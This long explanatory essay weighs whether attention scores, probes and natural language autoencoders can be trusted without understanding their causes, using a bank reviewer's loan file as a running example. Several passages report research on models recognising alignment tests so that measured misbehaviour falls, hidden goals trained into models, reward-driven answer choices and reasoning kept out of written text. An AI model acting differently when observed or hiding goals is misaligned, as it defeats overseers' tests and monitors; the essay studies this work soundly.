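A reviewer who only wants to know which passages of a loan file to read may not need to settle whether attention explains a prediction. The argument for leaving that question open has four steps:

1. The score has one job, which is to direct the reviewer's reading.
2. Someone has measured, on files like this one, how often the score misses relevant passages and how often it flags irrelevant ones.
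3. The reviewer reads each flagged passage and judges it without relying on the score.
4. The reviewer therefore doesn't need to know why a passage scored high.

Customs officers reason similarly when they open a suitcase because a trained dog sat down beside it. They can't explain how the dog detects contraband, but they know roughly how often it is right, and they search the suitcase before accusing anyone.

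### Where the argument holds and where it strains

Measuring the error rate precisely takes a lot of data. In the loan file, the 40 highest-scoring passages included 8 of the 10 that mattered, a recall of 80%. Because ten passages are a small sample, the 95% confidence interval for that recall runs from 44% to 97%. To narrow it to about five points on either side, the bank would need about 250 relevant passages. At ten per file, someone would have to read 25 full files, or 10,000 passages. The result would also apply only to that model, scoring method and kind of file, and critics of unexplained signals argue that such figures often don't hold under new conditions.

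By reading the 40 flagged passages, the reviewer can identify the 32 irrelevant ones, but not the two relevant passages among the 360 left unread. If the reviewer also reads 36 of those 360 at random, the chance of finding at least one of the two is only about 19%. The bank would have to pool such random checks from many files to learn how much its reviewers miss.

A reviewer doesn't need to know why a passage scored high to decide whether to read it. Suppose the reviewer learns that the lease footnote, passage 212, scored high only because its wording resembles the question. Reading the footnote takes a minute and settles whether it matters, so the reviewer should read it anyway. However, the same discovery would be a reason to doubt that the score will work on a file with different wording. Knowing the cause of a high score can therefore help the reviewer judge whether the measured error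 rate applies to the next file.

### Computational reliabilism

In epistemology, reliabilism is the view that a belief is justified if it comes from a process that mostly produces true beliefs. Durán and Jongsma applied this view to medical AI in *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?* (*Journal of Medical Ethics*, 2021). They argued for what they call computational reliabilism, the position that an algorithm's reliability gives doctors a reason to trust its results, so more transparency is not always necessary.

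Durán (2025), in *Beyond transparency*, sets out this position and contrasts it with the view that justification requires transparency. On the transparency view, a person is justified in believing an output if someone has shown how the algorithm reached it and the person has reason to accept that account. On Durán's view, the person is justified if and only if the output came from a reliable algorithm, meaning one that tends to produce mostly true outputs over an appropriate range of cases. A good track record is evidence of this tendency but does not guarantee it.

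Durán lists three kinds of evidence for reliability, called reliability indicators. The last column of this table gives a possible example of each for the loan file.

| Kind of indicator | Durán's examples | For the loan file |
|---|---|---|
| Technical performance | Validation against real data, benchmarks, tests on unfamiliar data | Recall and precision on files that someone has read in full |
| Scientific practice | Expert knowledge, links to established theories and concepts | Lending lawyers define what counts as relevant |
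| Social assessment | Debate, replication, testing | A second bank repeats the measurement |

Durán compares these indicators to the grounds for trusting a microscope, which include the laws of optics behind its construction, the user's knowledge and a scientific community that can accept or reject an observation. The comparison partly supports those who require an explanation, because the laws of optics explain why the image resembles the specimen, while no comparable theory connects a high attention weight to a relevant passage. The other indicators can still justify trusting a relevance score, but it starts with less support than a microscope.

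Durán argues that transparency is not sufficient, using the example of a neural network that Xiaolin Wu and Xi Zhang built in 2016 to sort about 1,850 ID photos into "criminal" and "non-criminal". The network reached an AUC of 0.954, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. When Wu and Zhang retrained it on randomly assigned labels, its accuracy fell to 48%, which suggests that it had not simply memorised the photos. Someone could identify the facial features behind each classification, but Durán argues that citing them to justify the classification would be circular. The features explain how the network reached its output, but they don't establish that the shape of a mouth is evidence of crime.

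Durán concedes in a footnote that a defender of transparency has a reply, since seeing which features the network used could reveal that none of them is scientifically relevant to crime. Transparency may then be better for identifying bad classifiers than for confirming that a classifier is good.

The same network shows that a known error rate is not enough either, which is why Durán requires more than technical performance. The four-step argument also assumes that checking what the signal flags harms nobody. Police could satisfy all four steps by using the network only to choose whom to investigate and then checking every case by ordinary means, but being investigated harms innocent people. The argument works for the loan file partly because reading a footnote does no harm.

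Durán's case that transparency is not necessary comes closer to the reviewer's situation. BenevolentAI, a system that searches biomedical data, picked out the arthritis drug baricitinib as a treatment for Covid-19. Durán imagines a version that only analyses data and has no medical theory built in. Researchers should not take its suggestion at face value, but they could accept it after fitting it into what they know about the disease and running clinical trials. Their justification would come from these later checks, as the reviewer's comes from reading passage 212. Researchers would not learn from the trials about good drugs the system had passed over, just as the reviewer learns nothing about the other passages by reading the flagged ones.

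The phrase "true most of the time" is also hard to apply to a filter. If a flag means "this passage bears on the breach", it is false for 32 of the 40 flagged passages, so the filter is unreliable. If the absence of a flag means "this passage does not bear on the breach", it is true for 358 of the 360 unflagged passages, or 99.4%, but a filter that flagged nothing would be right for 97.5% of the passages in the file. A good filter can justify the belief that the list as a whole probably contains most of the relevant passages. Durán leaves open how to weigh the indicators when they conflict, so the bank can't use the theory to decide what recall is high enough.

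### From justified belief to justified action

Durán and Jongsma argue that reliable results are necessary but not sufficient to justify a doctor's actions, and that people must still deliberate about what to do with them. Critics writing in the same journal agreed, arguing that a black-box diagnosis may justify a clinician in believing that a patient has cancer without justifying chemotherapy, which also depends on moral considerations.

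These critics found some of the paper's arguments compelling but still saw "reasons for fear", partly because the line between what to believe and what to do is not always clear in medicine. It can also be unclear in lending, because whether 80% recall counts as reliable depends on how much harm a missed passage does and who suffers it. The bank therefore makes a value judgement when it sets the threshold, before anyone acts on a result.

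In *Response to our reviewers* (2021), Durán and Jongsma attribute some doubts about reliabilism to "a practice too deeply rooted in transparency". That may be true of some critics, but explaining why people hold an objection doesn't answer it, and the point about thresholds doesn't depend on wanting transparency.

### Judging work on model internals by results

Some researchers in mechanistic interpretability, which studies how the internal parts of a neural network produce its behaviour, have reached a similar position for practical reasons. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025) announced that their team at Google DeepMind had stopped trying to fully reverse-engineer networks. They now judge their work by "proxy tasks", measurable tasks on current models that stand in for goals they can't yet test directly.

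The DeepMind team's main example concerns Anthropic's model Claude Sonnet 4.5. Its rate of misaligned behaviour on Anthropic's existing alignment tests had dropped to 0%, but largely because the model had become much better at recognising tests. Nanda describes the remedy in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*. Anthropic's researchers recorded the model's activations on a prompt about being in a test and on another about talking to a real user. They subtracted the difference between the two, called a steering vector, from the model's activations as it ran, and misaligned behaviour rose to about 8%. The DeepMind team concluded that "partial understanding sufficed".

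Nanda and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that the vector might also have contained concepts related to misalignment, in which case subtracting it could have caused the bad behaviour instead of revealing it. They doubt that this happened, but they call it an important possibility to check. Researchers can use the intervention to find transcripts worth reading without ruling this out, but they need to know more about what the vector does before treating 8% as the model's true rate of misbehaviour.

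The team's work on sparse autoencoders bears more directly on whether an understandable signal is also more reliable. A sparse autoencoder breaks a model's activations into many components that researchers hope to interpret individually. The team expected classifiers built on these components to hold up better on unfamiliar data, but they mostly did not. When researchers already knew which concept they wanted to detect, simple probes did better. Sparse autoencoders were more useful for suggesting new hypotheses. The team notes a partial exception in detecting personal information, where sparse autoencoders seemed better, though not on English-only data.

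AI safety researchers on an online forum had earlier distinguished "real" from "ersatz" interpretability. Real interpretability would mean fully understanding what a model does, how and why. Ersatz interpretability supplies clues, such as a probe that imperfectly detects when a model is representing blueberries. Attention maps would also count as clues. One participant suggested that such clues are useful in typical cases, while real understanding also helps in the worst case, where an unusual mechanism in the model leads to a wrong decision. Others thought the two kinds differed only in degree.

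Lindsey (2026) reports in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic's interpretability team has shifted its main focus from a long-term programme to understand networks fully towards work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. One reason is that models increasingly solve problems without writing their reasoning down. Lindsey's example is Claude Mythos 5.2, which does this much better than earlier Claude models. If what models write becomes less informative, monitors that read their activations become more valuable, even before anyone fully understands those activations.

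But Lindsey also cites a growing need to investigate why models misbehaved in real incidents, including cyber exploits against people and systems. An unexplained signal can alert investigators to such an incident, but they still have to find out why the model misbehaved.

### Whether usefulness crowds out understanding

In *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* (2026), the blogger yogesh argues that judging interpretability by results will crowd out efforts to understand models. Researchers who use model internals have to compete with simpler methods that avoid the extra work. Projects survive if they improve a metric, whether or not anyone learns from them how the model works, and eventually improving a metric becomes the only recognised form of progress.

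Yogesh's example is Anthropic's natural language autoencoders, which translate a model's activations into readable text. Anthropic acknowledges that users can't tell which part of an activation led to a given description, and that the text could describe something the activation doesn't contain. Yogesh concludes that the method fails to provide understanding and may also fail as a safety tool. Supporting the second conclusion requires measuring how often the method raises false alarms. A monitor that sometimes describes content missing from the activations will raise some, but it could still be worth using if false alarms are rare enough.

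Defenders of the older programme add that understanding itself has practical value. Gao (2025), in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, argues that knowing a model's mechanism can make it much easier to work out what is happening. A commenter on the DeepMind post objected more generally that Newton and Darwin could hardly have predicted the uses of their theories. A field that funds only work with a measurable payoff might therefore miss its most important discoveries.

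Nanda and colleagues accept part of this. They want some researchers to keep doing curiosity-driven work, though they disagree about how many. In reply to yogesh's objection, they also argue that a task can test understanding directly. In one experiment, researchers trained a hidden goal into a model, and other researchers who did not know the goal tried to find it. The DeepMind team notes, however, that the investigators had access to a dataset containing some obviously suspicious training documents, so some solutions amounted to a sophisticated text search. The task could therefore be solved without much insight into the model, although it was designed to reward such insight and seemed to require it.

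The objection is about how a field should divide its effort, and it is not a reason for the reviewer to ignore a score that works today. In the long run, though, if few people study why such scores work, there may not be many who can explain a sudden failure.

### Reading first, not reading, and justifying a decision

The evidence a score needs depends on how the reviewer uses it. If the reviewer will eventually read all 400 passages and uses the score only to order them, a mistake causes some delay. The score only has to work better than the alternative, such as reading from page one or searching for keywords, and nobody needs to know why it does.

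Using the score to decide what not to read requires much stronger evidence, because nobody sees the misses. The reviewer can check a passage that scores high, but has only the score's error rate to rely on when skipping one that scores low. Henry (2026), in *Whatever the Odds*, describes a similar asymmetry in safety work, quoting Nanda, who is optimistic that interpretability can demonstrate misalignment in a model but thinks that "failure to do so tells us little".

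The chance of missing something also grows with the number of relevant passages. If each has an independent 80% chance of landing in the top 40, the chance that all ten do is 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%. To have a 95% chance of catching all ten, the filter would need a recall of about 99.5% per passage. A reviewer with one afternoon can't read the whole file, so using the score may still be the best available choice. But the reviewer is then using the score to skip passages, not just to order them, and shouldn't report that the other 360 contain nothing of interest.

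If the bank justifies its decision to the borrower by saying that the model answered "yes" because of passage 212, it needs evidence that the answer depended on that passage and that the passage counted in favour of "yes". Recall and precision don't measure either of these. The bank can avoid this claim by having the reviewer read the footnote, compare it with the loan terms and explain the breach. The borrower can then dispute the reviewer's reasoning without knowing anything about the model.

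Even then, the borrower may have grounds to object to how the bank chose its evidence. Suppose that seven of the ten relevant passages point to a breach and three describe waivers that excuse it. A score that finds all seven breach passages but only one of the waiver passages still has 80% recall. The reviewer could correctly read every passage the bank cites, and all of them could be genuine, without seeing the two other waiver passages that would have helped the borrower.

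## The case that a signal is unsafe to use until its causes are understood

The bank's figure of 80% recall is an average over different kinds of passage, so it can change when the mix of passages changes. Suppose the score responds to wording. It catches 95% of the relevant passages that share terms with the question, but only 20% of the others. In the files the bank tested, 80% of the relevant passages share such terms:

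recall = 0.8 × 0.95 + 0.2 × 0.20 = 0.80

The bank then buys a lender whose lawyers use different terms. In the new files, only 30% of the relevant passages share wording with the question:

recall = 0.3 × 0.95 + 0.7 × 0.20 ≈ 0.43

The model and the score are the same as before. The 80% figure alone gave no reason to expect the drop, but anyone who knew that the score responds to wording could have predicted it before opening a new file.

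Critics of unexplained signals argue that an error rate describes only the conditions of the test, and that users need to know what produces the signal to tell when those conditions no longer hold. Reliabilists such as Durán ask for tests on unfamiliar data, but those tests cover only the changes that testers thought to try.

### Association, intervention and counterfactuals

*Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) formalises the argument. It applies Judea Pearl's causal ladder, which sorts questions by the evidence needed to answer them, to a language model that refuses some requests.

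Whether certain activations go together with refusal is an associational question. If h stands for the activations and y for whether the model refuses, the question is whether p(y | h) differs from p(y). If it does, a probe can predict refusals from h, but this is the kind of correlation Belinkov warned about. Something in an earlier layer could affect both h and the refusal. Attention maps are also correlational evidence. *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (Kadem and Zheng, 2026) traces how researchers moved from such maps to intervening on individual heads to establish causes.

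An interventional question is about what happens when someone sets h to a chosen value h̃ and lets the rest of the model run. Pearl writes the resulting distribution of y as p(y | do(h := h̃)). If the refusal rate changes, h affects refusals under the conditions tested. But other parts of the model may also be able to cause refusals, and the effect of h may disappear with a new jailbreak, which is a prompt designed to get around refusals.

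A counterfactual question is about a single case, such as what change to h would have made the model refuse a jailbreak prompt that succeeded. The answer depends on what one holds fixed, and Joshi and colleagues consider most counterfactual claims unverifiable without controlled supervision.

Recall and precision measure association. The reviewer intervenes by deleting passage 212 and running the model again. If the bank tells the borrower that the answer would have been "no" without the lease, it is making a counterfactual claim. The rerun only partly supports that claim, because other passages in the file would also have been different if the borrower had never signed the lease.

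Joshi and colleagues also ask whether the evidence can separate rival hypotheses, a property they call identifiability. Their example is two iron filings, one magnetised, that look and weigh the same but behave differently near a magnet. Likewise, a score that tracks relevance and a score that tracks wording could have the same recall on the bank's old files.

This is why they object to judging interpretability by results. Success on a test task supports a wider conclusion only if it rules out other internal explanations that would also pass the test but fail in real use. They cite model edits that stop working when someone paraphrases the prompt, and probes that fail on unfamiliar data.

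These failures show that the risk is real, but not that more interpretable signals avoid it. The DeepMind team found that classifiers built on sparse autoencoders mostly did no better than others on unfamiliar data. Joshi and colleagues attribute such failures to training data that had not determined which components should generalise. If they are right, researchers could name a component and still not know when it will work.

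In a pilot study, Joshi and colleagues compared 186 claims from 50 papers on model internals with the methods behind them. The wording of about half the claims allowed a stronger causal reading than the method supported. They attribute this to unsettled terminology and don't conclude that the findings are unreliable.

### Convincing results from untrained networks

In 2009, researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations and found brain regions that seemed to respond to the emotions shown. Some regions matched by chance because the researchers had tested so many without correcting for it. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) collects similar results for neural networks. Saliency maps can still look sensible after someone randomises a model's weights, and sparse autoencoders find apparently meaningful components in untrained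 transformers, so these results can't reflect anything the networks learned.

The paper proposes running the same analysis on B copies of the network with random weights and computing

p = (1 + number of random copies that do at least as well) / (B + 1)

With 20 copies, the smallest possible p is 1/21, or about 0.048, which is just below the usual threshold of 0.05.

The paper reports trying this on BERT with 100 random copies. Probes that predicted whether a film review was positive did far better than guessing at every layer, but the test could not distinguish them from probes on the random copies at any layer. Probes for parts of speech passed the test only in the middle layers. A third experiment used a small open model, Pythia-160M, to predict the coordinates of places from their names. The model's word vectors alone explained about 45% of the variation. Passing them through randomised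 layers lowered this to about 38%, while the trained layers did clearly better than random ones by the end of the network.

Probes can work on random networks because such networks still give different words different vectors. A probe can therefore learn that "waste" tends to appear in bad reviews, even if the network hasn't learned anything about reviews.

If a bank's probe for missed payments works equally well on a randomised model, the probe may be doing little more than matching words, and it could fail on files with different vocabulary. The bank might not care, since the probe would still find missed payments, but the control gives it some knowledge of the cause. The control can also take little compute. The paper notes that several variants, such as shuffling the labels, need at most one additional run of the model.

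Interventions can also leave the cause undetermined. In the paper's smallest example, a network copies its input X to two units, A and B, and outputs 1 if either unit is 1. Setting either unit to zero doesn't change the output because the other still carries the input. An explanation that mentions only A and one that mentions only B both reproduce every output, and they are equally simple, so choosing the simpler one doesn't help. Rejecting both requires more interventions. For example, setting B to 1 when X is 0 makes the output 1, which the explanation that mentions only A fails to predict.

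Explanations that seem valid can also contradict each other outside toy examples. *Evaluating Explanations* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) describes two research teams that studied the same algorithmic task and produced contradictory explanations of the same model, both of which seemed valid. Anyone who insists on understanding a signal before using it therefore also needs a way to tell whether an explanation is correct.

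### Why a head attends where it does

For a single attention score, researchers can now give part of the explanation. Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, use sparse autoencoders to write the vector at each position as a sum of features, which are directions that researchers can label, such as "banana". Suppose the position being updated has features uᵢ with strengths aᵢ, and the position it may read from has features vⱼ with strengths bⱼ. Then the score before softmax is

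q·k/√d = Σᵢ Σⱼ aᵢbⱼ(uᵢᵀMvⱼ) + remainder

The matrix M combines the head's query and key matrices and includes the division by √d. The remainder contains the terms involving a bias or the part of a vector that the autoencoder did not capture. Every other term belongs to one pair of features, so sorting these terms by size shows which pairs raised or lowered the score most.

Kamath and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku whether the colour of a banana is yellow, and it answered "Yes". When they changed "yellow" to "red", it answered "No". They found two groups of heads that attend from the colour word to "banana". The pair yellow–banana raises the score in what they call concordance heads and lowers it in discordance heads, while the pair red–banana has the opposite effects. They had expected the model to recall the banana's colour and compare it with the colour in the question, but they found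 no clear evidence of that.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that the yellow feature has strength 2, the banana feature has strength 3, and uᵀMv for this pair is 0.5 in a concordance head. The pair then adds 2 × 3 × 0.5 = 3 to the score. If a red feature also has strength 2, but uᵀMv for red and banana is −0.4, that pair lowers the score by 2.4.

To test the explanation, Kamath and colleagues kept the question about yellow, but weakened a yellow feature and added a red one in the input to these heads' queries. The concordance heads attended less to "banana", the discordance heads attended more, and the answer changed to "No". The same heads distinguish "18+5=23" from "18+6=23". A heat map that averages all the heads could highlight "banana" in both versions of the question, even though the attention supports opposite answers.

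The method explains a score, but the attention weight also depends on the scores at other positions. A position with a score of 3 gets 95% of the attention if the only other position scores 0, but 5% if the other position scores 6. Kamath and colleagues still have to look for important competing positions by hand.

Researchers may also find the immediate cause of a signal without learning what produced that cause. When researchers asked Haiku to choose the year the Second World War ended from three options, the relevant heads attended to 1945 because "correct answer" features were active there. But the autoencoder had failed to capture part of the vectors, and this hid much of how the model had recognised 1945 as correct.

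### What HeadVis found on ordinary text

An explanation that works on one prompt may not describe what an attention head does elsewhere. Luger, Kamath and colleagues (2026), in *HeadVis*, introduce a tool for examining a head's behaviour across a broad sample of text. They conclude from their own and earlier work that a head's behaviour across such a sample rarely matches what a narrow task suggests.

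Earlier research had found an attention head in Claude 3.5 Haiku that helps measure the width of a line by attending from one line break to the previous one. Luger and colleagues found that, on ordinary text, the same head also attends from the second token to the first when a long word is split in two, as from "ability" to "interpret". It does the same for years, attending from "776" to "1" in 1776. Someone who knew only about the head's role in measuring line width could not explain a high attention weight between two parts of a word.

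The model splits every year from 1000 to 1999 in this way, and the feature pairs suggested that the head handled all of them. But when Luger and colleagues varied the year in a fixed prompt, the head attended strongly only for 1000 to 1986. Both sides of the argument can cite this result. Nobody would have guessed this gap in the signal from typical examples, but the explanation did not reveal it either, and an ordinary test did.

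Other heads did something more general than researchers had thought. Induction heads typically find an earlier occurrence of the current word and copy what came after it. One matched sounds instead, attending at "gleam" to the line break after "dream". Another head had seemed to select answers to multiple-choice questions, but none of its strongest examples in ordinary text were such questions. It appeared to copy whatever the model had marked as relevant, which is close to what a reviewer of a loan file would want. However, Luger and colleagues don't yet have a description of this head precise enough to test.

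They only partly understand a fourth head, which tends to attend to things that don't belong together. They wrote 185 sentences that each listed five cities as belonging to one country, although one of the cities was foreign. In 98% of the sentences, the head attended from the country's name to the foreign city more than to any other city. This pattern was much less clear in ordinary text. In a passage about a trip to Zambia, for instance, the head attended from "Ivory" in "Ivory Coast" to the word "a" in "we've had a real laugh".

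The attention to "a" looks like noise, but Luger and colleagues found a cause. An earlier attention head had copied information about Zambia to "a" from the name of a Zambian charity. When they replaced "Ivory Coast" with "Zambia", the attention to "a" fell from 0.87 to 0.08. A reviewer who saw "a" highlighted would have learned nothing from reading it, because the relevant word was elsewhere in the passage.

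Lin and Chanin (2026) report in *HeadVis, plus NLA Contributions and more SAEs* that by June 2026 anyone could use HeadVis to explore more than 36,000 attention heads in 37 models. Explaining what heads do is much slower than viewing them. A relevance score averaged over a whole model combines the weights of many heads, most of which nobody has studied in detail.

### Natural language autoencoders

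The natural language autoencoders that yogesh criticised are a faster way to get an account of a model's internals. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) train two modified copies of a language model. One, the verbaliser, turns an activation h into a short text, and the other, the reconstructor, turns the text back into an activation ĥ. Training minimises the average squared distance between h and ĥ. For three Claude models, the reconstructions captured 60% to 80% of the variation in the activations.

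This objective does not require the text to be readable or true. To keep it readable, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues first train the verbaliser on summaries written by Claude, then penalise it for drifting too far from that style.

The texts that the autoencoder produces have helped investigators. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian, and the texts mentioned Russian long before the answer began. This led the researchers to suspect, and then find, training examples that paired translated prompts with untranslated answers. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) also describes a test in which an automated investigator looked for a motive that researchers had trained into a model. Without access to the training data used to implant it, the investigator found the motive 12% to 15% of the time with the autoencoder and less than 3% of the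 time with other tools.

In *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, Šekrst and Geld (2026) argue that a text can identify an activation without correctly describing what it does. They imagine a text whose first half links the activation to apologetic words such as "sorry", and whose second half describes the model as having decided to soften bad news. If the reconstructor can produce the activation from the first half alone, the second half can be false without lowering the score.

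Measurements support the general concern. *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (Lek, Xia and colleagues, 2026) examined four autoencoders that Anthropic had released for open models. Given only the text an autoencoder generated, another language model could pick the correct continuation of the original passage from ten options at least 96% of the time. Yet 76% to 93% of the assertions in these texts contradicted the passage or had no support in it. Some of the unsupported assertions may accurately describe what the model being explained expected to come next, so these figures don't directly measure how often the texts misdescribe the activations.

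The evidence on whether more training helps is mixed. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the rate of false claims about the input stayed roughly flat. Lek and colleagues trained three autoencoders of their own and found that unsupported assertions increased as reconstruction improved.

In *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, Dingeto (2026) tested whether the reconstruction score would detect false claims by changing claims to false alternatives, one at a time, and checking whether the reconstruction got worse. It got detectably worse for only about 2% of 1,517 claims. That is a lower bound, because a control test detected a topic known to be in the activation only 28% of the time. Even so, a good reconstruction score is weak evidence that any particular claim is true.

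Another objection is that the verbaliser may only rewrite the text around the activation. *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports a test on models trained to hint at a secret word without saying it. The verbaliser's texts included the word at 14% to 27% of positions. Copying alone can't explain this, though the verbaliser might have inferred the word from the hints.

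An intervention can test a claim more directly. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues asked Opus 4.6 for an odd number, but the system prompt indicated that even numbers earned a reward, and the model almost always gave an even one. They changed "rewarded" to "penalised" in the verbaliser's text and used the reconstructor to turn both versions into activations. Adding the difference to the model's activation made it choose odd numbers more often, and the effect was larger than with a random vector. Šekrst and Geld accept that this activation affects the choice. But they point out that it could represent a belief about the reward, the instructions in the prompt or a tendency towards a certain output, and that the edit would have the same effect in each case.

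Anthropic advises reading the texts for recurring themes and checking them by other methods. The loan reviewer uses a relevance score in a similar way but has an easier task, because the reviewer can compare a highlighted footnote with the terms of the loan, while nobody can directly observe whether a model believes it is being tested. Šekrst and Geld argue that Anthropic's advice therefore works least well for hidden beliefs and goals, which the tool is supposed to reveal.

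### Whether partial knowledge or continued testing is enough

Defenders of unexplained signals can reply that a filter requires much less knowledge than a full explanation. Joshi and colleagues agree that requirements differ between tasks. Researchers need to isolate the element that stores a fact to edit it, while to sort cases into two classes they only need to recover the model's representation up to an affine transformation. Such a transformation can rotate, stretch or shift the representation, but it keeps a straight boundary between the classes straight. A boundary fitted to old files may still be in the wrong place for new ones.

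The bank in the acquired-lender example needed to know only that recall depended on wording. It could have learned this without looking inside the model, by measuring recall separately for passages that share terms with the question and passages that don't. But it would first have had to think of checking wording, and partial knowledge of the cause helps with that. Luger and colleagues knew that the head they studied responded to years, so they varied the year and found the gap from 1987 to 1999. A random check of 50 years between 1000 and 1999 would have had only about an even chance of including any of those 13 years.

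Continued testing can also detect a large drop in recall with little reading. Suppose the bank has someone read one of the acquired lender's files in full, and stops using the score if it caught five or fewer of the ten relevant passages. If recall is still 80%, the chance of stopping by mistake is about 3%. If recall has fallen to 43%, the chance of stopping is about 79%. Both figures assume that the score catches or misses each passage independently. However, the bank may already have used the score on other new files by then, and a check this small would miss a rare but serious failure.

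Refusing to use the score also has a drawback, because the reviewer might have to fall back on a keyword search, which misses passages that use other words. Knowing why it misses them doesn't improve its recall. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* exempts exploratory work, which is meant to generate hypotheses, from its statistical requirements, and choosing what to read first is arguably exploratory. The demand for a causal explanation is more persuasive when people can't check new cases, or when even the first few failures would do serious harm.

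Much of the disagreement depends on four empirical questions. Does removing high-scoring inputs change the model's output? Do high scores help inspectors find the passages or image regions they are looking for? Can people use the scores to choose which cases to review, and does this still work when the cases or the model change? And do people who see the scores make better decisions, or do they overlook more of what the scores don't highlight?

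## Whether high scores mark the inputs that change the output

Leave-one-out ablation of the loan file takes 400 runs of the model, while a relevance score takes one or a few. The score can replace ablation only if it predicts ablation's results. The studies that test this all compare scores with some form of ablation, so they can miss the same effects that ablation misses.

### What ablation misses

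Leave-one-out can miss a fact that appears in more than one place. In *One Fact, Many Places*, Yuan, Yao and colleagues (2026) measured how common such repetition is in long documents with charts and tables. They took questions from a standard benchmark and used a language model to search each document for other places that stated the required fact. Of the 154 usable test questions, 19.5% had at least one such copy. In a larger sample, the share was 54% for questions about financial reports. Human reviewers who checked some of the model's work found copies it had missed, so the overall share may be closer to a third.

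Yuan and colleagues then covered the location the benchmark lists as evidence with a grey box and asked the question again. When the input contained another copy of the evidence, 86% of Qwen2.5-VL-7B's correct answers stayed correct, but only 31% did when boxes covered the copies too. Across four models, 41% to 56% of correct answers stayed correct with the single box but became wrong once every copy was covered. These figures come from only 25 to 32 answers per model, but the effect was much larger than when random lines of the same total area were covered.

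Deleting one passage therefore tests whether the model needed that passage, while deleting every passage that states a fact tests whether the answer depends on the fact. If passages 88 and 301 of the loan file report the same missed payment, neither test shows which of them the model used.

Unlike leave-one-out, deleting random halves of a file gives credit to passages that duplicate each other. Suppose the model says "yes" with probability 0.9 if it can read passage 88 or passage 301, and with probability 0.1 if it can read neither. Leave-one-out gives both passages a score of zero. Now suppose the reviewer runs the model many times, deleting each passage with probability one half in each run. The probability of "yes" is always 0.9 when passage 88 is kept, but averages 0.5 when it is deleted, because passage 301 is present in half of those runs. Both passages therefore score the difference,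 0.4. This is half the 0.8 that a passage would score if it were the only source of the fact.

Yuan and colleagues found this pattern with ContextCite, a method that fits a linear model to random ablations of a single text. When the listed evidence had a copy, it scored about a third as high as evidence without copies. All the copies together scored about as high as a single source. *AttnTrace* (2025) reports that the attention on each text also falls when several texts could each produce the output alone.

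The model's training is another source of redundancy. Trinh, Zhu and Szyller (2026), in *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows*, give the example of a manual page stating that a command works in version 1 of a software library. If the model learned this in training, deleting the page doesn't change the output, so the page scores near zero even though it supports the answer. They compared how four ablation-based methods ranked passages before and after a model was trained on related material. For Llama 3 8B, the two rankings overlapped by 0.36 to 0.43, where 1 means identical.

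Trinh and colleagues count this as a failure, because a passage that supports an answer still supports it after the model has learned its content. But a lower score can be correct as a measure of what influenced the output, since the model may no longer need the passage. A low score doesn't show that the passage is irrelevant. For example, a loan file might quote a well-known statute that decides the case, and the quotation could score zero.

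### Why relevance propagation departs from leave-one-out

Relevance propagation needs only one backward pass through the network, so it would be a substitute for ablation that takes less computation if the two methods' scores agreed. You et al. tested whether they do, using BERT models that classified the sentiment of short sentences (SST) and full reviews (IMDb) about films. Their tests included two versions of relevance propagation for transformers. AttnLRP propagates relevance through both the attention weights and the value vectors, while CP-LRP treats the attention weights as constants and propagates it only through the value vectors.

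The table shows how well each method's scores correlated with leave-one-out. The last two columns come from a different test, which removed words one after another, starting with either the highest-scoring or the lowest-scoring. A larger gap between the results of the two orders means the ranking better separates important words from unimportant ones.

| Method | Correlation, SST | Correlation, IMDb | Removal gap, SST | Removal gap, IMDb |
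|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | 1 | 1 | 0.78 | 3.14 |
| Integrated gradients | −0.05 | 0.00 | 0.12 | −0.72 |
| Attention rollout | 0.08 | 0.04 | 0.35 | 1.47 |
| AttnLRP | 0.22 | 0.25 | 0.83 | 6.36 |
| CP-LRP | 0.52 | 0.26 | 0.79 | 6.75 |

You and colleagues trace the disagreement to two parts of the attention computation. One is multiplication, where AttnLRP's scores depend on the order of the operations even when the order doesn't change the result, as in 2 × 3 × 4. To check that this also happens in a trained network, they built two image classifiers with the same weights and outputs that multiplied their matrices in different orders. AttnLRP's scores for the two classifiers had a correlation of only 0.79, and both sets had a correlation close to zero with leave-one-out. Integrated gradients gave both classifiers identical scores, but these also failed to predict the effect of removing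 an input, since their correlation with leave-one-out was −0.37.

The other part is softmax, which AttnLRP approximates by its slope at the current input. The slope describes small changes well but can miss the effect of removing a token. For example, when a head's scores are large but similar, its attention is nearly flat and the slope hardly distinguishes one token from another, even if removing one would change the output a lot. CP-LRP skips the softmax step, which raised the correlation on SST from 0.22 to 0.52. Skipping it helped most in the middle and later layers. On IMDb it made almost no difference, which You and colleagues think may be because longer texts contain more correlated features.

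The removal gaps are a reason for caution about using leave-one-out as the reference. On IMDb, both versions of relevance propagation had about twice the gap of leave-one-out. Redundancy could explain this, because a long review may express the same opinion in ten places. Deleting all ten changes the prediction, but deleting any one changes little, so leave-one-out can't rank them well. A correlation of 0.26 with leave-one-out therefore doesn't show that relevance propagation chose the wrong words. Integrated gradients and rollout did worse than leave-one-out on both tests, so redundancy doesn't explain their poor results. The evidence covers only BERT and the small image classifiers.

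### Learning which heads to trust

Cohen-Wang and colleagues use ablations to learn how to combine attention weights, so that nobody has to ablate each new text. Their method, Attribution with Attention (AT2), starts from the observation that some heads attend to the evidence for an answer and others do not. It works as follows:

1. Take a text and the model's answer, and divide the text into parts such as tokens or sentences. For each head h and part i, add up the attention on the part's tokens and average over the tokens of the answer. Call the result aₕᵢ.
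2. Hide each part with probability one half by blocking attention to it, and record the probability that the model would still give the same answer. Repeat this 32 times with different random choices.
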